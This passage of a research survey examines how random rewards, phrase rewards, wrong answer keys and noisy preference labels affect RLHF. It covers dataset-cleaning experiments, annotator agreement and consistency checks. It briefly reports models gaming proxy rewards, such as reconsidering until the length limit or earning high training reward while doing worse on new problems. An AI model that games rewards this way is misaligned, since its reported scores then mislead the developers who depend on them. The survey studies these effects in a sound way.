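Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of each word. Suppose the limit is 20%. A word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a word with a probability of 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random rewards raise probabilities as often as they lower them, but clipping blocks more of the increases for rare words than for common ones, so the model's usual habits become stronger. One such habit was reasoning by writing code without running it, which rose from 65% of responses to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama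 and OLMo models, which may not have had an equally useful habit to strengthen.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) disputes this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it argues that clipping has too small an effect to account for the gains, and that the gains also appear in models outside the Qwen family. Chen and colleagues suggest that random rewards do less harm to strong models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains their reasoning: a model that is usually right produces few wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

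Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards can help a model retrieve memorized answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, its main evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On new problems the model couldn't have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

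*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces this retrieval to particular layers of the network. But it treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterward as one the model had memorized, which assumes part of what the paper tries to explain.

Memorization doesn't seem to explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on some logic tasks that the models could already do fairly well. Random rewards didn't help Llama on math, or either model on harder logic problems. The paper concludes that the effect depends on how well the model's existing abilities fit the task, and that correct rewards remain the best choice. The training questions matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it was trained on math questions. When it was trained on ordinary chatbot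 conversations, they hardly helped on one math test and lowered its score on another.

Rewarding certain phrases can also improve accuracy for a while. Lv and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B a small reward for each of 40 expressions such as "first I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, close to the result with correct rewards. It later fell because the model kept reconsidering its work until it reached the length limit, sometimes after finding the right answer.

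Results from training with wrong answer keys need similarly careful interpretation. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

However, some of the supposedly wrong answers may have been right. Bridgewater (2026) describes a study by Zhu and Kang that found many correct answers in earlier training data labeled "100% incorrect". With more carefully checked data, accuracy was over 9% lower after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. The gap in the earlier work was about 5%.

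### Choosing a control

Random rewards can improve a model, so improvement over the untrained model doesn't show that a grader's judgments were useful. A developer also needs to train the same model with random rewards and compare the results. If training with the grader raises the model's score from 50 to 72 and training with random rewards raises it to 70, the grader's judgments account for only two of the 22 points.

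The score before training can also be misleading. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. If that means percentage points, the increase is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with standard evaluations of the same models, and argue that the papers' starting scores were too low.

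In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the measured benefit of training depended heavily on how randomly the untrained model chose its words. Their untrained Qwen model got 20.6% of sums right at the setting used in training, but 53.3% at a less random setting. Training with the "Certainly" grader produced a score of 64.3%, which is about 44 points above the first baseline but only 11 above the second. The model trained with the "python" grader did not beat either baseline.

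A developer should also repeat the test on another family of models and on problems written after the models' training data was collected. Few studies have done enough of this. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Much of the evidence on how well models tolerate bad graders therefore comes from the family in which random rewards have worked best.

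## Experiments in cleaning real preference data

Developers who clean real preference data don't know for certain which labels are wrong, unlike researchers who flip labels on purpose, so they have to guess which ones to remove, flip, relabel or give less weight. They usually test these guesses by training one model on the cleaned data and another on the original data, and seeing which does better.

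### How many labels look wrong

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF for *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, giving each model the pairs in a different order. For every pair, they averaged the ten models' reward gaps (the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score). The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

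To check whether negative gaps indicated labeling mistakes, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set and compared its labels with the originals in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the group with the largest gaps, 54.4% in the group with gaps near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. Many of the disputed labels near zero probably aren't mistakes. In one such pair, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both responses just ask what kind the user wants.

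Another automated estimate is that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are suspect. These can't all be random mistakes, because then even a perfect judge would agree with only 61% of the labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained OPT-125M, a very small language model, on 30% of the dataset, and it agreed with 63.8% of the remaining labels. Either some of the suspect labels are right, or some of the errors are systematic and the small model learned to repeat them. Automated checks also miss mistakes that the models doing the checking share with the annotators, so they can't rule out an error rate above 39%.

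### What human checks added to AI checks

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to clean nearly all the public preference data they could find. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources. In over 99% of the pairs, language models had written the prompt, the responses or both.

Before cleaning the data, they trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them combined, then averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. The best single dataset gave 69.4 and the combined data gave 68.9, so adding all the other datasets to the best one didn't help.

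The worst dataset was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which gave an average of 44.8. On a benchmark of ordinary users' preferences, the reward model trained on it picked the preferred response 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The labels could still be correct, because the annotators had chosen the less harmful of two responses, which may often be the one that ordinary users like less.

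The researchers then cleaned the data in two stages. In the first, people and AI judges worked through about a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. Human annotators verified the labels of some pairs, which became gold labels.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs that AI judges had labeled, and tested it on the gold labels.
3. They looked for unverified pairs similar to the gold ones. They took up to eight for each gold pair the reward model got wrong, and fewer where it was confidently right.
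4. A group of AI judges labeled the new pairs. Each judge's prompt included similar pairs with gold labels as examples.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and used no new human labels. The researchers trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs. They generally kept a pair if its label matched this model's preference and that of either the first reward model or the AI judges. This left 26 million pairs.

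On an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs, the researchers compared this process with simply using more data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not lift the reward model above its seed version, which they had trained on a small starting set. With curated pairs, scores kept rising. They also repeated the eight rounds of the first stage without any human labels. These are the average benchmark scores after the eighth round:

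| Who checked the labels | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs flipped and put back |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72.2 (nothing removed) | not applicable |
| AI judges and a reward model | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| AI judges, a reward model and people | 79.0 | 83.0 |

A smaller experiment on the first round gave the same ranking. Cleaning by AI judges alone raised the seed model's score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while human cleaning raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-verified examples to the AI judges' prompts raised the score by another 0.9 points over their unaided labels.

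But human labels were not always good. In a separate test, the same annotators labeled three similar batches of pairs under different conditions. The reward model started at 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search, AI tools and a detailed protocol | 74.2 |

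The 0.4-point gain from human labels alone may be luck, because reward models trained on the three batches had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is too large to explain that way. The labels that helped most came from annotators who had a lot of machine help. Under the protocol, they had to look up factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could also consult other AI models, but had to make the final decision themselves.

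Liu and colleagues also measured how often different kinds of annotator matched their gold labels. On pairs with an objective answer, AI judges alone matched 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and AI judges given human guidance and similar gold examples 93%. The gold labels came from the same team and protocol, so these figures partly measure how well each method followed the team's guidelines.

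Careful labels cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, less than the $1 or more that Lambert gives for an ordinary human preference label. Each took between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 labels for $10,000 to $70,000. Some of the researchers labeled pairs without pay, so the true cost was probably higher.

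The 8-billion-parameter version of the finished reward model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Training on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the early 16-million-pair version of the curated data, was enough to beat that earlier model.

The researchers also used the reward models in reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four tests of its written answers before this training. Training with an older Skywork reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while training with the new one raised it to 40.9. The older reward model's feedback was therefore worse than none for Llama-3.1-8B, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 40.0 to 45.9.

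The weak result for AI-only cleaning may be out of date. Liu and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025 and could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on the whole dataset. Today's models would probably do better, at least on questions of fact, math and code.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 fully automatic cleaning methods on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They called the benchmark PrefCleanBench. For each method and dataset, they cleaned the data, trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. A separate reward model scored the final model's answers.

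One cleaning method asks GPT-4o to score both responses in a pair and flags the pair as suspect if the rejected response scores higher. Another trains eight models on the dataset itself and flags the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, much as Wang and colleagues did. A third uses six public reward models and flags a pair when a majority of them, or in a stricter version all of them, score the rejected response higher. Other methods don't use the labels and choose pairs by their prompts, for example by keeping the 6,000 most complex ones. The table shows the average reward for ten of the options, including no cleaning.

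| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
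| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee disputed gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Five of the 13 methods flip labels instead, and in 17 of their 20 results across these datasets, the model did worse than with no cleaning. Removal did harm less often, but it still lowered average reward in 13 of 32 results.

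Yeh and Li conclude that several judges are better than one. Removing pairs by the committee's majority vote beat removing them with GPT-4o on every dataset. But removing only the pairs that the whole committee disputed did worse than using GPT-4o alone on three of the four datasets, so having more judges was not enough. The comparison also varied more than the number of judges, because the committee was made up of six specialized reward models, GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, and the methods removed different numbers of pairs.

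To explain the difference, the researchers looked at pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed. In many of them, the two responses were about equally good or both harmful. They suggest that GPT-4o keeps about half of these pairs because it has to pick one response, while the committee removes more of them because its votes are mixed. But if six models each voted at random, four or more would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep about two-thirds of such pairs, more than GPT-4o. The committee may have done better because its members were better judges of these datasets.

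The results for PKU-SafeRLHF are especially hard to explain. Removing the pairs that all six models disputed cut average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but also removing the pairs that four or five models disputed raised it to 8.48. If the first group was so valuable that removing it halved the score, removing even more data should not have helped. Something besides label quality must be affecting these scores, perhaps chance differences between training runs.

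### Does a smaller, cleaner dataset win?

The benchmark's broader claim is that smaller, cleaner datasets can outperform larger, noisier ones, but one of its two measures, the win-tie rate, makes this claim look better supported than it is. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o judged the cleaned-data model's answer at least as good as the original-data model's. If two equally good models tie on 20% of prompts and split the rest evenly, each has a win-tie rate of 60%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates between 58% and 69%, yet ten of them lowered the average reward.

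Average reward has a different problem, because reward models both filtered the data and scored the answers. The scoring model was not on the committee, but Liu and colleagues class it as a derivative of the older Skywork reward models, and one of those was on the committee. Related reward models may favor the same kinds of answers, so some of the gain may only mean that the trained model learned to produce those kinds of answers.

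Yeh and Li partly address this by repeating the scoring with two other reward models. Majority removal still improved the results on all four datasets with one model and on three with the other. The exception was UltraFeedback, where none of the 13 methods did as well as no cleaning. In a small check on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, human judgments also agreed well with GPT-4o's.

Majority removal raised average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of eight training algorithms and the four datasets. It was less consistent when DPO was used to train four other base models. It helped all four on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered average reward in five of the eight results on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Whether cleaning helps therefore depends on the dataset, and HH-RLHF, where so many labels look wrong, is one of the easiest to improve.

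UltraFeedback shows how cleaning can fail. As reward-gap filtering removed more of the data, average reward fell steadily:

| Share of UltraFeedback removed | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.11 |
| 10% | 3.99 |
| 20% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 3.84 |
| 40% | 3.73 |

UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4's ratings, so their errors are probably more systematic than random. A model trained on the same labels can't easily detect systematic errors. The pairs the model flagged may have been mostly close calls, which can still be useful. In Wu's experiments, close pairs provided a large part of what a reward model learned.

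It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from removing wrong labels. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts, about 4% of HH-RLHF, raised average reward from 6.00 to 6.72 without checking any labels. Each model made one pass through its data, so models given smaller datasets trained less and stayed closer to their starting point, which alone might improve some results. A control would remove the same number of pairs at random, but none of the 13 methods does this.

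Running a filter is cheap. Yeh and Li estimate that checking all of HH-RLHF with GPT-4o costs about $350, and that the committee takes less than six hours on four high-end GPUs. Finding out whether the filter helped costs more, because it requires separate training runs and an independent evaluation.

### When to remove a label and when to flip it

Flipping preference labels did harm in most of the PrefCleanBench results but helped in two other projects. Wang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by average reward gap, divided it into ten equal parts, and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two parts with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Flipping the labels in the lowest two parts made the resulting reward models much more accurate.

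A below-chance score doesn't prove those labels were mistakes. The researchers had selected the pairs whose labels went against what reward models learned from the whole dataset, so a model trained only on those pairs would learn the opposite. Some of the labels may have been sincere minority preferences. But GPT-4 disagreed with 84% of the labels in the lowest group of 500, which suggests that most of those were wrong.

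In the full training runs, the methods that flipped or softened suspect labels scored lower than ordinary training on the original validation labels, but their results on GPT-4's labels were steadier and better overall. They also made reinforcement learning more stable. GPT-4 rated the resulting language models much better at handling harmful requests and only slightly better at handling ordinary ones.

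The earlier rule for what labels are worth gives a rough guide to when flipping pays. Suppose a check flags a small batch of labels, errors are random, and the remaining labels have accuracy p. Training with equal weights benefits from the batch only if its accuracy is above

1/2 + (2p − 1)/4

If the remaining labels are 86% accurate, this comes to 68%. The best treatment then depends on how many of the flagged labels are wrong:

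| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Best treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 32% | Keep them |
| 32% to 68% | Remove them |
| More than 68% | Flip them |

The second stage of the Skywork project was well above the threshold for flipping. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and with 92% of their flips. Adding flipped pairs from the 14 million discarded ones to the training data raised the average benchmark score of an experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6.

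Older reward models were much worse at finding mistakes. When Liu and colleagues used two of them as filters, people agreed with 69% to 72% of the labels the models kept but only 57% to 61% of the labels they flipped. The formula puts the break-even point for these flips at about 60%, so flipping would be no better than removal. An updated version of one of these models was part of the PrefCleanBench committee, whose flips may have been about as unreliable. Human guidance seems to have made the difference in the Skywork data. When the researchers cleaned it without human labels, putting the flipped pairs back lowered the reward model's score at seven of the nine stages they measured.

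Flipping the label can't repair some pairs. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. The responses tended to be generic or made up, so neither was worth preferring. If both responses to a dangerous request are harmful, flipping the label trains the model toward the other harmful response. Removal works for these pairs and for mislabeled ones, which may be why it was safer.

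### Giving labels different weights

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, a reweighting method for datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. RGPO first runs a version of Dawid and Skene's algorithm to estimate each annotator's reliability and label each pair as A better, B better, or tied. It then drops the ties and weights each remaining pair according to how strongly the reliable annotators agreed.

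A pair gets a weight of 0.88 if five equally reliable annotators all agree and 0.51 if they split three to two, so even a badly split pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs judged by 227 annotators. They measured its win rate against GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and adjusted the AlpacaEval 2 win rate for response length.

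| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO with the weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| DPO with the new labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| DPO with both (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| DPO without the annotators' least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |

RGPO's weights had almost no effect on their own, and most of the benefit came from the new labels. RGPO also classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so in practice it filters data as much as it weights it. Asking annotators how confident they were and dropping the least confident labels achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard, but little of it on AlpacaEval 2.

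Huang and colleagues also trained Llama on 11,824 HelpSteer2 pairs from a collection of disagreements, and here ordinary training was worse than no training. After DPO, Llama's score fell from 30.3% to 28.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.9% to 35.0% on Arena-Hard. RGPO brought the scores to 31.8% and 36.7%, so the feedback then helped slightly on AlpacaEval 2 but still hurt slightly on Arena-Hard. With SimPO instead of DPO, the Arena-Hard score fell to 6.1%. RGPO raised it to 26.1%, still well below the 36.9% before training.

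HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each judgment, so the researchers treated all annotators listed in the same position as one person. RGPO therefore can't have learned much about individual annotators. Its improvement on this dataset may come mainly from dropping tied pairs, which it estimated at 32% of the data.

### Keeping only confident AI labels

Afzali and colleagues trained a weak annotator, OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 30% of the human-labeled response pairs and used it to relabel the other 70%. They calculated its confidence in each label from the gap between its scores for the two responses. They then trained a larger model either on the 30% of these AI labels with the highest confidence or on all of them, weighted by confidence.

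The table compares both with DPO on the full set of human labels. It shows how often Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the trained model's answer above the same model's answer from before preference training.

| Larger model and HH-RLHF data | All human labels | Confident 30% of AI labels | All AI labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, helpfulness | 70.2% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
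| OPT-1.3B, both | 71.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 65.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 58.5% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 72.7% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

Keeping only the confident labels was clearly better than using all the human labels in two of the six tests, about equal in two, and worse in two. Weighting was better in five of the six and needs no cutoff. The best cutoff varied between datasets, and a strict one threw away too much data.

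A small model could give better labels than the people it learned from, even though it agreed with them less than two-thirds of the time, because random errors in its training labels partly cancel out. If 75% of the human labels are right and the rest are random mistakes, a model that agrees with 63.8% of them would be right about 78% of the time, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the human ones. Its most confident labels would be more accurate still. The model could still be confidently wrong where the human errors were systematic.

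The gains may be overstated. The researchers ran each experiment once, and the jump from 58.7% to 70.8% on helpfulness is much larger than the other differences. Before preference training, they also trained each larger model to imitate the responses its own annotator chose. The human-label and AI-label models therefore had different starting points, and a weaker starting point is easier to beat. The evaluator is also a reward model, so it may favor the same obvious features that make a small model confident.

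### Learning from a few clean labels

A developer with some gold labels can use them to estimate how unreliable the other labels are. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for ratings of single responses, such as a thumbs up or down. The method estimates two error rates for each response: the chance that a good response got a bad rating, and the chance that a bad one got a good rating. It adjusts these estimates until the corrected ratings match the clean ratings of similar responses. It then trains the reward model with a corrected loss like the one by Natarajan and colleagues, but with separate error rates for each response.

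The researchers took three datasets and treated the original ratings as correct. They kept 5% of the ratings clean and added artificial errors to the rest, with some responses more likely to get a wrong rating than others. They measured each reward model with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that gives every response the average score. The table includes TrainRef, the strongest rival method with access to the clean ratings, and SelectiveRM, the strongest without it.

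| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ratings, no correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM (no clean ratings) | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef (clean ratings) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM (clean ratings) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

On HelpSteer, training on the uncorrected ratings produced a reward model that was worse than giving every response the average score. Estimating a separate error rate for each response accounted for much of the improvement. The clean ratings may have mattered less, because SelectiveRM came fairly close to CleanRM without them.

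The better reward models also led to safer language models. After reinforcement learning with the uncorrected reward model, Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 for safety on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests. With CleanRM, it scored 0.79.

Real errors may be harder to correct than these artificial ones, which came from a formula based on another reward model's predictions. The main comparison also leaves out a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, so a developer can't tell whether adding the other 95% of the ratings, even after correction, improved the model.

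## What real annotators and deployed products show

Most preference pairs have no gold label, so developers rarely know how accurate their annotators are. They can more easily measure how often two people choose the same response, and several RLHF projects have published that figure.

### What an agreement rate can mean

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that the people who labeled its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For HH-RLHF, Wu reports 63% agreement between the researchers and the crowd workers. Wu's own 50 participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time.

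These figures are not accuracy rates. An agreement rate of 63% could arise in several ways:

| What could be happening | Crowd workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Researchers and workers are equally accurate and err independently | about 75% |
| Researchers are right 90% of the time, and errors are independent | about 66% |
| Researchers are always right | 63% |
| Everyone is right on 26% of pairs and guesses on the rest, where the responses are equally good | no real mistakes |

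These differences affect whether a developer should buy the labels. If errors are random, matching one perfect label takes four labels at 75% accuracy, but about 15 at 63%. High agreement doesn't guarantee quality, because annotators who share a habit, such as choosing the longer response, agree even when they are wrong.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested whether disagreement between annotators comes from the response pairs, the annotators or the way the question is asked. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 response pairs from HH-RLHF, with two people judging each pair. In one task, they chose the better response or said that neither was better. In the other, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out their preference from the ratings.

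Two people expressed the same preference on 59% of pairs in the first task and 54% in the second. Each person's own answers matched across the two tasks 60% of the time, so people agreed with themselves about as often as they agreed with someone else. Most of the changes in a person's answers were mild, such as preferring one response in the first task and rating both equally in the second. People reversed their own preference on 12% of pairs, while two different people chose opposite responses on 19% of pairs in the first task.

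Annotators also disagreed strongly about different pairs in each task. The overlap was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that the same pairs were disputed in both tasks. A developer who deletes every disputed pair may therefore be deleting pairs that people could have agreed on if asked a different question.

### Disagreement as a difference in values

Removing unusual labels can also remove sincere minority opinions. Researchers who raise this pluralist objection argue that much disagreement reflects people's tastes and values, not mistakes.

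Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving out cases where the differences were only slight, they found that annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded possible reasons for each disagreement. A pair could have more than one. These were some of the most common:

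| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator could prefer either response without making a mistake.

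The usual ways of combining labels hide such differences. If three of five people prefer response A, a majority vote records only that A won. A reward model trained on that label has the same target as if all five had agreed, although a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favored one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. This happened even when they trained the models on each person's label separately.

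Majority voting can also nearly erase a minority's view. Suppose 20% of people find a certain kind of joke harmful and everyone else finds it harmless. If five randomly chosen people judge each joke, those who object will form a majority only about 6% of the time. According to earlier research cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), majority votes can leave out whole demographic groups in this way. Dropping annotators who often disagree with the majority would make the problem worse by removing objectors before their votes are counted.

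Some evidence links these disagreements to who the annotators are. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 prompts. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more often tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

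These traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. But a person's values may not follow from their age or politics. AI safety models also predicted ratings better when adapted to individual people, which suggests that the differences between people are partly systematic. Some of this improvement could come from how people use the scale, since a model can learn that someone rates everything 20 points above average even if that person's values are no different.

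A label can also leave out the reason for a person's concern. For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence, and analyzed 5,372 of their written comments. Many raised problems outside those categories, such as distorted faces they found frightening. One person wrote that most people would mistake red paint in an image for blood. A filter given only this person's "harmful" label might well classify it as careless.

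The objection is strongest for questions of taste, offense and acceptable risk, and weakest for questions of fact, such as whether the square root of 9 is 3.16. But Zhang and colleagues' categories show only why reasonable people might disagree about a pair, not why these annotators did. Someone who clicked at random on the necklace question could have produced the same disagreement as someone who likes short answers.

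### Asking the same person twice

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels don't express a preference at all, though it accepts that people have different values. It draws on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy questions months apart, many of their later answers were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. Many of these people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

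The researchers sort annotators' answers into four kinds:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the wording.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from a problem with the task, such as a misread response or a criterion that people interpret differently.
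- A **genuine preference** stays much the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

One proposal is to exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and to fix the questions that produce constructed preferences and artifacts. Methods for representing different values should then apply to the genuine preferences that remain.

This is their answer to the pluralist objection. A person who sincerely disagrees with the majority should give the same answer when asked again, while someone with no preference may not. Like Dutta and colleagues' consistency filter, repeated questions can therefore catch unreliable answers without penalizing unpopular ones.

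Ghafouri and colleagues first measured how often people contradict themselves in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to AI models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. They looked for pairs of similar exchanges that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart and found 136, which they report as 19.9% of similar pairs.

That percentage is uncertain. Only 65 of the 136 pairs contained the same response, so some people may have given different scores because they were judging different answers. A check in the paper's appendix, using the same similarity threshold, found many more similar pairs and put the inconsistent share at 54.9%. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

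The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same response from the same model, and classified each by reading it:

| Type | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% |

One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model as both 87 and 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the person had in mind.

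These shares describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of preference labels are non-attitudes. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. The scores for "Hello" are hard to defend, but a person who hesitates over Kanye may have real but conflicting values.

PluriHarms included three pairs of differently worded prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's harm ratings for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated the first 100 and the second 0.

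Some of these differences are reasonable. In another pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, one prompt included the words "without exploiting them" and the other was a request for detailed steps. A careful reader could see the second as riskier. Large differences were also much less common on the third pair (5%) than on the other two (22% and 24%). Three pairs are too few to show how often wording changes people's judgments in general.

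### How many repeats it takes

Repeating questions is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating. Repeating 5% adds 500 ratings and $250 to a $5,000 budget.

The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this is only enough to identify the most and least consistent people. On preference pairs, someone who guesses will repeat their choice 50% of the time, with a standard error of 11 percentage points after 20 repeats. Someone who is right 75% of the time, with independent random errors, will repeat their choice 62.5% of the time. These rates are only about one standard error apart, although only the second person's labels are useful. The 100 repeats per person in the researchers' budget would separate the two much better.

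Consistency also doesn't prove that an answer is right. Someone who always chooses the longer response would easily pass a consistency check, as would someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative". Repeating items can therefore reveal random errors but not systematic ones. To find differences in interpretation, the researchers suggest interviewing annotators or comparing how groups of people respond to particular items.

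### When filtering changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how inconsistent annotators affect the combined harm ratings in PluriHarms. Because the dataset has few equivalent prompts, they grouped prompts by broader themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from grouping the same person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings were no more alike within themes than across them.

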